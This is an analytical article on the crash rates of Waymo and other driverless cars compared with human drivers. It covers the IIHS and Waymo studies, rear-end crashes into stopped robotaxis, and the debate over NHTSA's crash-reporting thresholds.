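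Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so their rate was 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's cars therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo wasn't yet driving without a human.

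Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles are counted, and the miles driven by both are in the denominator. In 2022 the national figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate overstates Waymo's rate relative to that of human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

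### How much depends on the judgement calls

Some press coverage was sceptical of this sorting, notably Hughes (2026) in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. The worry is fair, because the result depended heavily on which crashes were counted. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 the researchers were sure about would have given 0.5, an eighth of the human rate.

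For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, about 203 of its 372 crashes would have to be police-reportable, which would mean the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 they rejected, or 45%. This can be checked against the federal reports, which record whether the police were involved. Across all companies, the police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no. Adding 16% of the 308 rejected Waymo crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

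As a second check, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. It marked 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as yes or maybe, against the institute's 21.6%. Jang also found that the narratives leave things out, which affects anyone who works from them. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model rated a police report unlikely and the narrative never mentioned the police. The true number of police-reportable crashes is therefore probably somewhat higher than either estimate, though it would have to be far higher to close the gap.

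The overall ratio also combines cities with very different human crash rates. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where humans crash often. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.33.

The results differ much more between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3.6% higher in Austin (rounded to 4% in the institute's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The Austin result means very little, since Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes in 16 million miles. Allowing only for chance in that count, its rate there could be anywhere from about 4% to 58% lower than the human rate, so the advantage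 is probably real but could be small.

The number of miles people drive is also uncertain. The federal estimate for the San Francisco area rose by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2024, while the estimate for Phoenix fell by nearly a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. They used the figures after checking that this made no real difference to their conclusions.

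### Crossing collisions, and a share turned into a rate

T-bone and angle crashes are the institute's closest category to collisions at crossing points. Waymo's cars had 0.46 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 1.18 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.39 (interval 0.26 to 0.59). The comparison is based on 23 Waymo crashes, some of which may have happened at driveways, but it is the most direct independent evidence of how often driverless cars have the type of crash that makes intersections dangerous.

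Waymo's cars had 61% fewer T-bone and angle crashes per mile than human drivers. Even so, these 23 crashes made up 36% of Waymo's total, compared with 29% of the human total, because Waymo's rates for other types, such as single-vehicle crashes, were even further below human rates. Shares alone can therefore make crossing traffic look like a particular weakness of Waymo's.

The same arithmetic works for the shares of crashes at intersections that Andriola and colleagues found. Applied to the institute's rates, those shares give:

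- Waymo: 68.5% of 1.28 = 0.88 intersection crashes per million miles
- Human drivers: 34.9% of 4.06 = 1.42 intersection crashes per million miles

So a fleet can have twice the human share of its crashes at intersections and still have 38% fewer of them per mile.

This is only an illustration, because the samples don't match. The shares include Cruise cars, cars with safety drivers, minor contacts and freeway crashes, all of which the institute's rates leave out.

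Even if all of Waymo's police-reportable crashes had happened at intersections, its rate there would be 1.28, compared with 1.42 for human drivers. The conclusion depends more on the human figure, which is probably too low, because leaving out freeways would raise the share of human crashes at intersections. A comparison per crossing would probably favour Waymo further, but nobody has published one.

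### Waymo's own count of intersection crashes

Waymo's researchers have compared its cars with human drivers several times. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with an injury. ("RO" means rider-only, Waymo's term for driving with no human behind the wheel.) The 7.1 million miles were too few to learn much about particular kinds of crash.

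By 2025 there were enough miles to sort crashes into eleven types. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in intersection crashes between vehicles. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with an injury than the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). This category covers vehicles that cross or turn into each other's paths. If another driver runs into the back of a Waymo car at a red light, the crash is counted as front-to-rear, even though it happened at an intersection.

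The result has held up as the mileage has grown. Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles through June. Its cars had 15 intersection crashes with an injury, while human drivers would be expected to have 404 over the same distance. That is again 96% fewer, and the interval is now only about 94% to 98% if the 404 is treated as exact. For intersection crashes in which an air bag deployed, the figures were 12 against 241. An earlier version of the page, with data through December 2025, had 10 injury crashes against 262 expected, so the next six months added 5 against 142, which is about the same ratio.

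In these figures, intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 39% of those that human drivers would have had. Counts by location suggest the opposite. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear.

The widely reported 95% drop in serious crashes is less certain than the figure for intersections. The percentage in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covers crashes with a serious injury or a death, of which Waymo counts 3 against an expected 58. Waymo includes a crash in this count only once a police report confirms how bad the injury was, and lists the severity as unknown until then. With so few cases, a handful of late reports could noticeably change the percentage.

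### Building the human benchmark

The 404 expected crashes are a modeled estimate for human drivers, so the accuracy of the 96% figure depends on the model. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then makes two adjustments, both of which can raise the estimated human crash rate.

One adjustment to the human crash rate accounts for injury crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the reported number by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. It adjusts only injury crashes because there is no comparable estimate for air bag crashes. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, so a national figure may not fit the cities where it operates.

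Without the correction, the human rate for all injury crashes drops from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. For intersection crashes, the expected number drops from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 would still be 95% fewer.

The other adjustment is for location. Waymo divides each city into small map cells, works out the human crash rate in each one, and weights it by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown would instead be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The adjustment is sound in principle, because without it a fleet could look dangerous simply for working where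 crashes are common, but it has a large effect in one city.

| City | Police-reportable crashes per million miles (Teoh and colleagues), Waymo / human | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo), Waymo / benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% |
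| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | Not covered | | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% |

Among large cities, Waymo performs best in San Francisco by the company's own figures but poorly there by the institute's, mostly because their estimates of how often humans crash in the city differ. Teoh and colleagues also give human rates for injury crashes alone, which were 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix, 1.73 in Los Angeles and 1.27 in San Francisco. Correcting for underreporting raises these to 1.96, 2.54 and 1.87. The corrected rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost match Waymo's benchmarks, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times the corrected rate.

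Geography probably explains much of this. The institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo in those years drove mainly in the city, where streets are denser. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, which would make their 35% too low. Even so, a factor of 3.6 is a large difference to accept without evidence, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. If Waymo's San Francisco benchmark were 1.87, the expected total would fall from 1,024 to about 625. Waymo had 183 injury crashes, so it would still have 71% fewer than human drivers, compared with the 82% it reports.

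Repeating the exercise for the 404 would require city-level figures for intersection crashes. But even if that number were halved, Waymo would still have 93% fewer such crashes. The institute's figure for T-bone and angle crashes is lower, at 61%, partly because the institute included crashes without injuries, didn't correct for unreported human crashes and counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The reduction in crossing collisions depends on how serious a crash has to be to count, but it was above 60% in both studies.

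### Empty cars

Teoh and colleagues accept that Waymo's injury rate is low partly because some of its cars had nobody inside to be hurt when they crashed. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Twenty-five of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the car was carrying someone.

Of the 64 crashes, 21 hurt someone or had an unknown injury outcome, a rate 75% below that of human drivers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the occupied cars' crashes, there would have been about 29 such crashes, and the reduction would be 66%. This correction is rough because empty cars may drive on different streets and at different times.

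Jang used a different measure, the share of crashes above a certain severity in which someone was hurt. It was 66% for human drivers, 28% for driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars on this measure. They account for a smaller share of Waymo's overall safety advantage, most of which comes from having fewer crashes.

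Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that air bags deploy whether or not the seat is occupied. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with an air bag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries. The air bag comparison is persuasive because it also doesn't use the correction for underreporting.

A crash rate per mile doesn't show how many extra miles a taxi drives empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If someone leaves their own car at home and the taxi drives two miles for every mile they ride, the institute's ratio of 0.32 gives the trip 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 times the crash risk, a reduction of 36% instead of 68%. Human taxis drive empty too, though Streetsblog USA (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars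 spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

Waymo argues on its safety page that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%. The arithmetic is wrong and understates Waymo's case, because a fleet with 80% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive five times as many miles as the trips it replaced before crashes rose. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or walked, every mile it drives is an extra one, which adds crashes even at a low rate per mile.

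### Mapped areas and slow streets

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and nearly half of its police-reportable crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. The figure for human drivers in the institute's data was 8%, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of those crashes. Crashes on slow streets are usually milder, so some of the fall in injuries may be due to the streets rather than the driving. Weighting by location partly corrects for this by comparing Waymo with people who drive in the same neighbourhoods.

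Neither study adjusts for the time of day, which may make Waymo look worse in the comparison. Human crash rates rise late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Neither study covers heavy snow, because the cities involved get hardly any.

It's also unclear how well the results apply to other cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints Waymo research which found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Waymo rightly uses this to argue against national benchmarks, but it also means that a fleet with the same crash rate everywhere could look far safer than human drivers in Memphis and only about average in Boston. Teoh and colleagues accordingly limit their findings to the places and the company they studied.

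### Who did the counting

In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (January 2026) argued that we don't know whether they are. At the time, much of the evidence came from Waymo's own staff. The institute's study six months later was a partial response, because its researchers chose a different benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count.

The study isn't fully independent, however. The mileage and crash narratives come from Waymo, and two of the three researchers had worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist. Company narratives can influence a reader's judgement, as Jang found when using a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Given the companies' accounts, the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle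 in only 7 of them, even though Jang had instructed it to use only the points of contact.

Waymo publishes the list of crashes behind its figures, with their federal report numbers, and its mileage by map cell, so outsiders can redo the calculations. Waymo would be breaking a federal order if it hid an injury crash. To keep the comparison even, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers also omit them. But if a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits someone else, the crash won't appear in the robotaxi's rate.

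Insurance claims can be compared without interpreting crash narratives. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over about 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

### Which human drivers

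The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA complains that this standard is far too low. Teoh and colleagues, who compared Waymo with how people actually drive rather than how well they could drive, agree that a crash rate below the human rate doesn't make a fleet "safe".

It would also be useful to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. For them to match Waymo's crash rate in the institute's data, impaired or inattentive drivers would have to account for at least 68% of all human crash involvements, even if they did almost none of the driving, and for more if they did a fair amount of it.

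Professional drivers might be a tougher standard. In July 2026, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *"Man bites dog" comes for robotaxis*, replied that a single crash made up a third of the statistical case. In that crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver doing 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The impact pushed that car into an empty Waymo waiting in the line. Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers across different kinds of crash.

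### Companies without mileage

The institute could count crashes for other companies but could not work out rates without their mileage. Of the 159 police-reportable crashes, Waymo had 89 (including those with a safety driver), Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and all the rest had 10 between them. These counts don't show which company crashed most often per mile.

Cruise is the most important gap, since it ran a large driverless service in San Francisco until October 2023. Of its 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, 32 were in that city. With 32 crashes, Cruise would have had to drive about 13 million miles there to match the institute's human rate of 2.40 per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses filings with a state regulator that show about three-quarters of a million driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo.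 It reports a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, with minor contacts included. The filings and the institute's crash counts may not cover the same months, so dividing those crashes by the filed mileage would not give a reliable rate.

T-bone crashes also made up a larger share of Cruise's driverless crashes (29%) than of Waymo's (17%). Teoh and colleagues thought the driverless car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These differences could easily be chance, since Cruise had only 41 crashes and Waymo 64, and shares don't measure how often crashes happen per mile. Still, the differences are a reason not to assume that Waymo's record applies to every driverless car.

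Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This seems to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding's result for turning, but they included all turns and cars with safety drivers.

The finding is suggestive at best, because the language model's classification of turns can't be checked against the federal forms and 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. As a check, Jang counted every collision between vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The driverless share was still lower, at 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but it exceeded the human share once Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

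Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the institute's study period. Chinese companies run large driverless fleets in China, where the American reporting order doesn't apply, so those crashes aren't in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues want American companies to report mileage by month and location, and to say whether a human was supervising.

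## Struck from behind while stopped

At 3:46 one morning in September 2026, a driverless Waymo car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane in Atlanta. A car going the same way moved left into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. This account comes from Waymo's federal crash report, reproduced in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of incidents involving commercial robots.

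On these facts, the Waymo was stopped where it should have been. But the narrative doesn't give the other car's speed, whether its driver braked, or how long the Waymo had been waiting. The public version also omits the street and the date, so an outsider would struggle to match it to a police report.

### How common these crashes are

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) gives the most thorough official count. NHTSA analysts read the federal reports on 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and classified each by type. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them. Rear-end crashes were the largest group, at 31%, and in 97% of those the automated vehicle was the one in front.

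The fact that driverless cars rarely rear-end other vehicles could by itself explain the 97% struck share, so the figure doesn't show that other drivers hit them unusually often. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the struck share for all drivers together is 50%. A fleet that never ran into anyone would have a struck share of 100%, even if other drivers hardly ever hit it. Among driverless cars, Wiacek's team counted 256 struck and only 6 striking.

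Of the driverless cars struck from behind, 78% (about 200 cars) had stopped, 13% were moving at a steady low speed and 9% were slowing down. Red lights apparently account for about 39% of the cases in which the struck car had stopped or slowed, traffic jams for 19% and stop signs for 13%. If those shares are right, most of these cars stopped or slowed where any driver would have.

The "stopped" category can also include cars that have only just come to a halt. If a car brakes sharply and the driver behind hits it half a second after it stops, the braking may have caused the crash even though the car was stationary at impact.

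About 63% of the 1,033 driverless cars in the data, or roughly 650, had stopped by the moment of impact. Less than a third of these, about 200, were rear-ended. In 163 crashes, another vehicle backed into a driverless car. In another 234, a vehicle going the same way sideswiped one, and about three-quarters of those driverless cars had stopped, parked or pulled over for a passenger.

Many of these crashes happen at the kerb or in parking lots rather than at intersections. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a companion presentation on the same data, quotes a report in which a rider opened the rear door on the traffic side and a passing SUV hit it. The driverless car is coded as the struck vehicle, although where it stopped to let the rider out may have contributed to the crash. Espeland also warns that the figures are descriptive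 and do not support claims about safety.

### From a nudge to a high-speed impact

Some of these crashes begin with both vehicles stopped. In May 2025 a Waymo was waiting in a queue at a red light in Atlanta when the SUV behind it, which had also stopped, rolled forward into it. Waymo reported damage only to the SUV. It described almost the same crash in Phoenix that December, with damage to both vehicles. Waymo gave no reason in either report for why the vehicle behind moved, though the driver may have looked away or expected the queue to move.

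In others, the driver behind never stops. A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet a second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 99 feet before braking. Hard braking (at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity) takes another 97 feet. A driver who first notices the stopped car from less than about 196 feet away will hit it or have to swerve. In one crash that Waymo reported, a car approached a red light at high speed and began to swerve right. Its front left corner hit the Waymo's rear right corner. A passenger who wasn't wearing a seat belt alleged a minor injury.

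Crashes into stopped cars are usually mild. Teoh and colleagues, in the IIHS study, judged that only 14% of the 429 crashes in which the automated car had stopped were definitely or possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 43% when the car was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. But stopped cars are involved in so many crashes that they still account for many of the more serious ones. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, 28 happened while the Waymo was stationary.

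A stopped car can also contribute to the crash. At 3:15 a.m. one day in November 2025, a Waymo stopped at a red light in Atlanta, and two pedestrians tried to get in but couldn't. When the light turned green, the Waymo didn't move, and a car hit it from behind. Waymo reported the crash because one of the vehicles needed a tow. Staying put was probably right, since driving off could have hurt the people at the doors. But a driver approaching a green light doesn't expect a stopped car in the lane, and the narrative doesn't include how long the light had been green or whether the Waymo had its hazard lights on.

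Teoh and colleagues examined 53 police-reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies. The automated car struck the other vehicle in three of them, but the researchers thought it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, the automated car was hit from behind.

### Are driverless cars hit more often?

The best-known evidence on how often automated cars are struck from behind comes from test cars with safety drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used California crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020 and the mileage that companies filed with the state. Cars in autonomous mode were struck from behind 17.2 times per million miles (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 20.7). Leaving out 18 crashes in which the safety driver had taken over just before the impact lowers the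 rate to 14.5.

For human drivers, Goodall used a "naturalistic" study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers from 2012 to 2014. He chose it over police records because such studies pick up light bumps, most of which police records miss. The volunteers included too many young and old drivers, so he weighted the results to match the ages of American licence holders.

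| Struck from behind, per million miles | Test cars | Human drivers, all roads | Human drivers, business and industrial areas | Human drivers, dense urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| While stopped | 8.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| While moving | 8.4 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

(The last two rows don't add up exactly to the first in the original either.)

The test cars' rate is nearly five times the human rate on all roads, but only two to three times the human rate in built-up areas, where the companies did most of their testing. The urban column is also very uncertain because it contains only about five crashes.

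Compared with human drivers in business and industrial areas, the test cars were struck about five times as often while stopped but only 1.3 times as often while moving. Goodall infers that if the cars' behaviour contributed, the problem was more likely when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. That is reasonable, but his rates are per mile, not per stop. If the driver behind fails to stop once in every million stops, whoever is in front, a car that stops five times a mile will be hit five times as often per mile as a car that stops once a mile. Test cars that drove mainly on busy streets and came to a full stop where many people roll through could have had a much higher rate for this reason alone.

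The rate also differed greatly between the two main companies, at 43.6 for Cruise, which tested mostly in downtown San Francisco, and 10.4 for Waymo, which tested mostly around suburban Mountain View. Waymo's rate is just above the interval for human drivers in business and industrial areas, 6.1 to 9.4, though Goodall describes it as within that interval. Waymo's own interval starts at 7.5, so the difference could be chance. Waymo's cars had stopped in 79% of their struck-from-behind crashes, and Cruise's in 30%. Waymo's earlier figure is almost the same as the 78% in Wiacek's driverless data, most of which is from Waymo.

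Eric Teoh and David Kidd, two of the three IIHS researchers, had reached a similar result in 2017. According to Goodall, they found that Google's test cars were struck from behind 7.1 times per million miles, compared with 2.7 for human drivers.

Their 2026 study points the other way. For police-reportable crashes between two vehicles, the results were:

| Role in the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
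|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Struck the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |

The two human rates are identical because each of these crashes puts one human driver in each row. Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, and the difference from the human rate is far too large to be chance. The evidence that they are struck less often is weaker. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 22 such crashes instead of 13, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1. The study's abstract gives the 40% reduction without that caveat. The data are consistent with a large advantage or with none, but a rate several times the human one is very unlikely.

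### Why the answers differ

Part of the difference comes from how hard an impact had to be to count. Goodall counted the slightest touch, while Teoh and colleagues left out anything a reasonable person wouldn't report. In slides for Virginia's Autonomous Driving Workgroup (2026), Goodall put the rate for American human drivers at 20.2 crashes of any severity per million miles and 3.3 police-reported ones, so counting only police-reported crashes cuts the rate by a factor of about six.

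But the threshold can't explain all of the drop in the automated rate. Between the two studies, the human rate of being struck from behind falls by a factor of 8, from 3.6 to 0.43, and the automated rate by a factor of 66, from 17.2 to 0.26. Only about one in five of the front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined passed their test, which accounts for a factor of 5. Something else must have reduced the automated rate by a further factor of about 13.

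Wiacek's count can be used for a rough check that, like Goodall's analysis, includes crashes of any severity. It lists 256 driverless cars struck from behind through June 2025. If all of them had been Waymo's, and Waymo had driven only the 50 million driverless miles it completed by the end of 2024, the rate would be 256 ÷ 50 = 5.1 per million miles. Waymo's true rate must be lower, because some of the cars were Cruise's and Waymo kept driving in 2025. So Waymo's driverless cars have been struck less than half as often as its test cars were in Goodall's data. The 5.1 is above the human rate for all roads but below both rates for built-up areas.

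Several changes could have contributed. Cruise accounted for more than half of the crashes in Goodall's study but none of those used to calculate the IIHS rates. Waymo moved most of its driving from Mountain View to Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and rewrote much of its software. Automatic emergency braking has also become common in ordinary cars, so the driver behind is now more likely to have help braking. This should also reduce how often human-driven cars are struck, so a human benchmark from 2012 to 2014 is probably too high for a comparison today.

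Waymo's own injury figures fit the later result. Nearly half of its 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles were front-to-rear, a little over 0.3 per million miles, whether the Waymo was the front or the rear car. In the IIHS data, front-to-rear crashes make up 31% of human drivers' crashes. If they make up the same share of the human injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, the human rate of front-to-rear injury crashes would be about 1.2 per million miles, and Waymo's would be roughly 70% lower. The IIHS study found the same reduction for front-to-rear crashes of all kinds. Neither figure separates out crashes involving stopped cars. A rate per stop would be more informative than any rate per mile, but nobody has published one.

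The insurance comparison by Waymo and Swiss Re used liability claims, so it leaves out most crashes in which a driver hits a waiting car from behind. Those claims normally go to the insurer of the driver who hit the car.

### When the impact is severe

In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a queue of cars at a red light, killing someone and pushing another car into a Waymo. The Waymo's software could not plausibly have changed the outcome, but the crash still counts as a fatal one involving a driverless car. In statistics that omit each vehicle's role, it looks the same as a fatal crash that the software caused.

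A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 began similarly. According to the narrative in The Machine Record, a Waymo was waiting at a red light at 2:53 a.m., in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes. An SUV travelling at high speed crossed two lanes to the left and entered the Waymo's lane. The SUV's driver steered right at the last moment, and the SUV's front left side hit the Waymo's rear right side. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

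The person hurt was therefore the driver who hit the stationary car. The federal form records the worst injury to anyone in the crash, so a count of "serious injuries in Waymo crashes" would include this driver. The narrative also wrongly places Scottsdale in California.

### Whether companies should report them

In the spring of 2026, NHTSA's request to renew its crash-reporting order started an argument over the $1,000 reporting threshold for these crashes. The threshold, in force since June 2025, lets companies leave out of their reports most light bumps in which another vehicle hits their car.

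Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, went further in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*. He proposed that a crash shouldn't count as a safety incident if the automated car was stationary or passive and another party struck it. He argued that manufacturers can't influence such crashes and that counting them hides the failures manufacturers could fix.

This would make the headline figures easier to read, but it would also remove the Scottsdale crash and the San Francisco pile-up, or move them to a separate category if an air bag or another protective feature activated. Someone would also have to decide beforehand that the automated car contributed nothing. In the November 2025 crash at the green light, Waymo would have made that decision about its own car. Marsh proposed a separate measure of unnecessary stops, which might catch some of these cases, but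 only if the company recognised the stops as unnecessary.

The carmakers' lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash, noting that sensors can push the cost of a small bump above $1,000. The December 2025 nudge in Phoenix seems to be an example, since Waymo filed it under the monthly rule, which normally covers a struck car only if the damage is at least $1,000. The threshold therefore probably filters out fewer light bumps than NHTSA intended.

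Others wanted minor crashes put back in the reports. VDOT (2026), Virginia's transport department, called low-speed rear-end crashes "important leading indicators" of known problems and cited a finding that automated vehicles are struck from behind at five times the national average. The finding comes from Goodall's comparison of 17.2 with 3.6, in a study VDOT paid for. The higher figure is from test cars that had stopped running by March 2020, and VDOT's letter doesn't mention the age of the data or how far the gap narrows in built-up areas. The department also cited "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no reason, but the investigation it referred to concerned driver-assistance systems in moving cars. That investigation is a reason to collect reports of sudden braking, but it provides little evidence about cars waiting at red lights.

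AAMVA (2026), the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, made a better argument. Hundreds of light bumps might show that one company's cars are hit unusually often on a certain type of road or after a software update, even though a single bump shows almost nothing. However, AAMVA misread the rule, treating damage above $1,000 and the automated car's role as conditions that must both be met. Either is enough, so a company must still report a crash that causes more than $1,000 in damage when its car was the one struck.

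AAMVA also suggested that an automated car which fails to dodge an approaching vehicle may have a defect. That standard is hard for a car stopped at a red light to meet. A driver approaching at 45 mph can wait until about 1.5 seconds before impact to brake hard and still stop in time. Until then, the waiting car can't distinguish a driver who will brake late from one who hasn't seen it. If it then accelerates briskly, at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, a car that doesn't brake will still hit it about 14 feet further on, at a closing speed of 34 mph instead of 45. The impact would be milder, but the waiting car would probably be in the crosswalk by then. If other cars were queued in front of it, it would have no room to move forward.

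The IIHS (2026) comment, signed by Teoh, proposed a compromise in which NHTSA would align its main reporting rule with the crashes people report to the police. Companies would report minor crashes on a shorter form if the agency wanted those reports for finding defects.

NHTSA kept the order as it was. In defending the filter, it wrote that companies must still report the more severe crashes involving stationary cars, "such as when there is an injury or airbag deployment". This overstates the rule for injuries, because an injury alone triggers a report only if someone is taken to hospital. The passenger in the September 2026 Atlanta crash alleged a moderate injury, but the register lists no hospital visit, and Waymo filed the crash under the monthly rule for property damage. If the injury had been the same but the damage only $900, Waymo would not have had to report the crash.

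Leaving these crashes out saves a modest amount of time and money. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), NHTSA estimates that each report takes a company two hours and costs it about $253, and that agency staff usually need about 15 minutes to review one. At those rates, a thousand more reports a year would cost the industry about $253,000 and take the agency 250 hours. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers these estimates too low, mainly because carmakers must check whether each crash they hear about qualifies. This problem applies less to robotaxi companies, which own and monitor their fleets.

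NHTSA has also stopped collecting some of the data that its own analysts used. Wiacek's data end in June 2025, the month the filter took effect, and a later count using the same method would miss many of the lightest impacts. California still requires a report for any damage, so the gap will be largest outside the state, in places such as Phoenix and Atlanta. VDOT warned in April that weaker federal rules might lead more states to set up their own. By August, Goodall was presenting a staff recommendation that Virginia collect the same data as California, with minor adjustments.

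## Struck from behind while turning or yielding

One afternoon in February 2026, a driverless Waymo car was waiting in a left-turn lane in San Francisco. When the light turned green, it moved forward and then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass. The driver behind, who had also been waiting, moved forward and ran into it. Waymo's federal report says that its car needed a tow and that a passenger alleged a minor injury.

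In another San Francisco crash that month, at 10:56 p.m., a Waymo started moving on a green light and stopped almost immediately for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The car that had been waiting behind it didn't stop and hit it. Elsewhere, a Waymo turning right waited for one pedestrian to clear its lane, started again, then stopped for another who was nearing the crosswalk, and an SUV hit it from behind.

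All three Waymos were stationary at impact, so most statistics group them with cars that had been sitting at a red light. But when a car moves off, the driver behind has a reason to follow and may not expect it to stop again a moment later. The automated driving system may therefore have contributed to these crashes, even though the other vehicle hit the Waymo.

### Turning crashes in the reports

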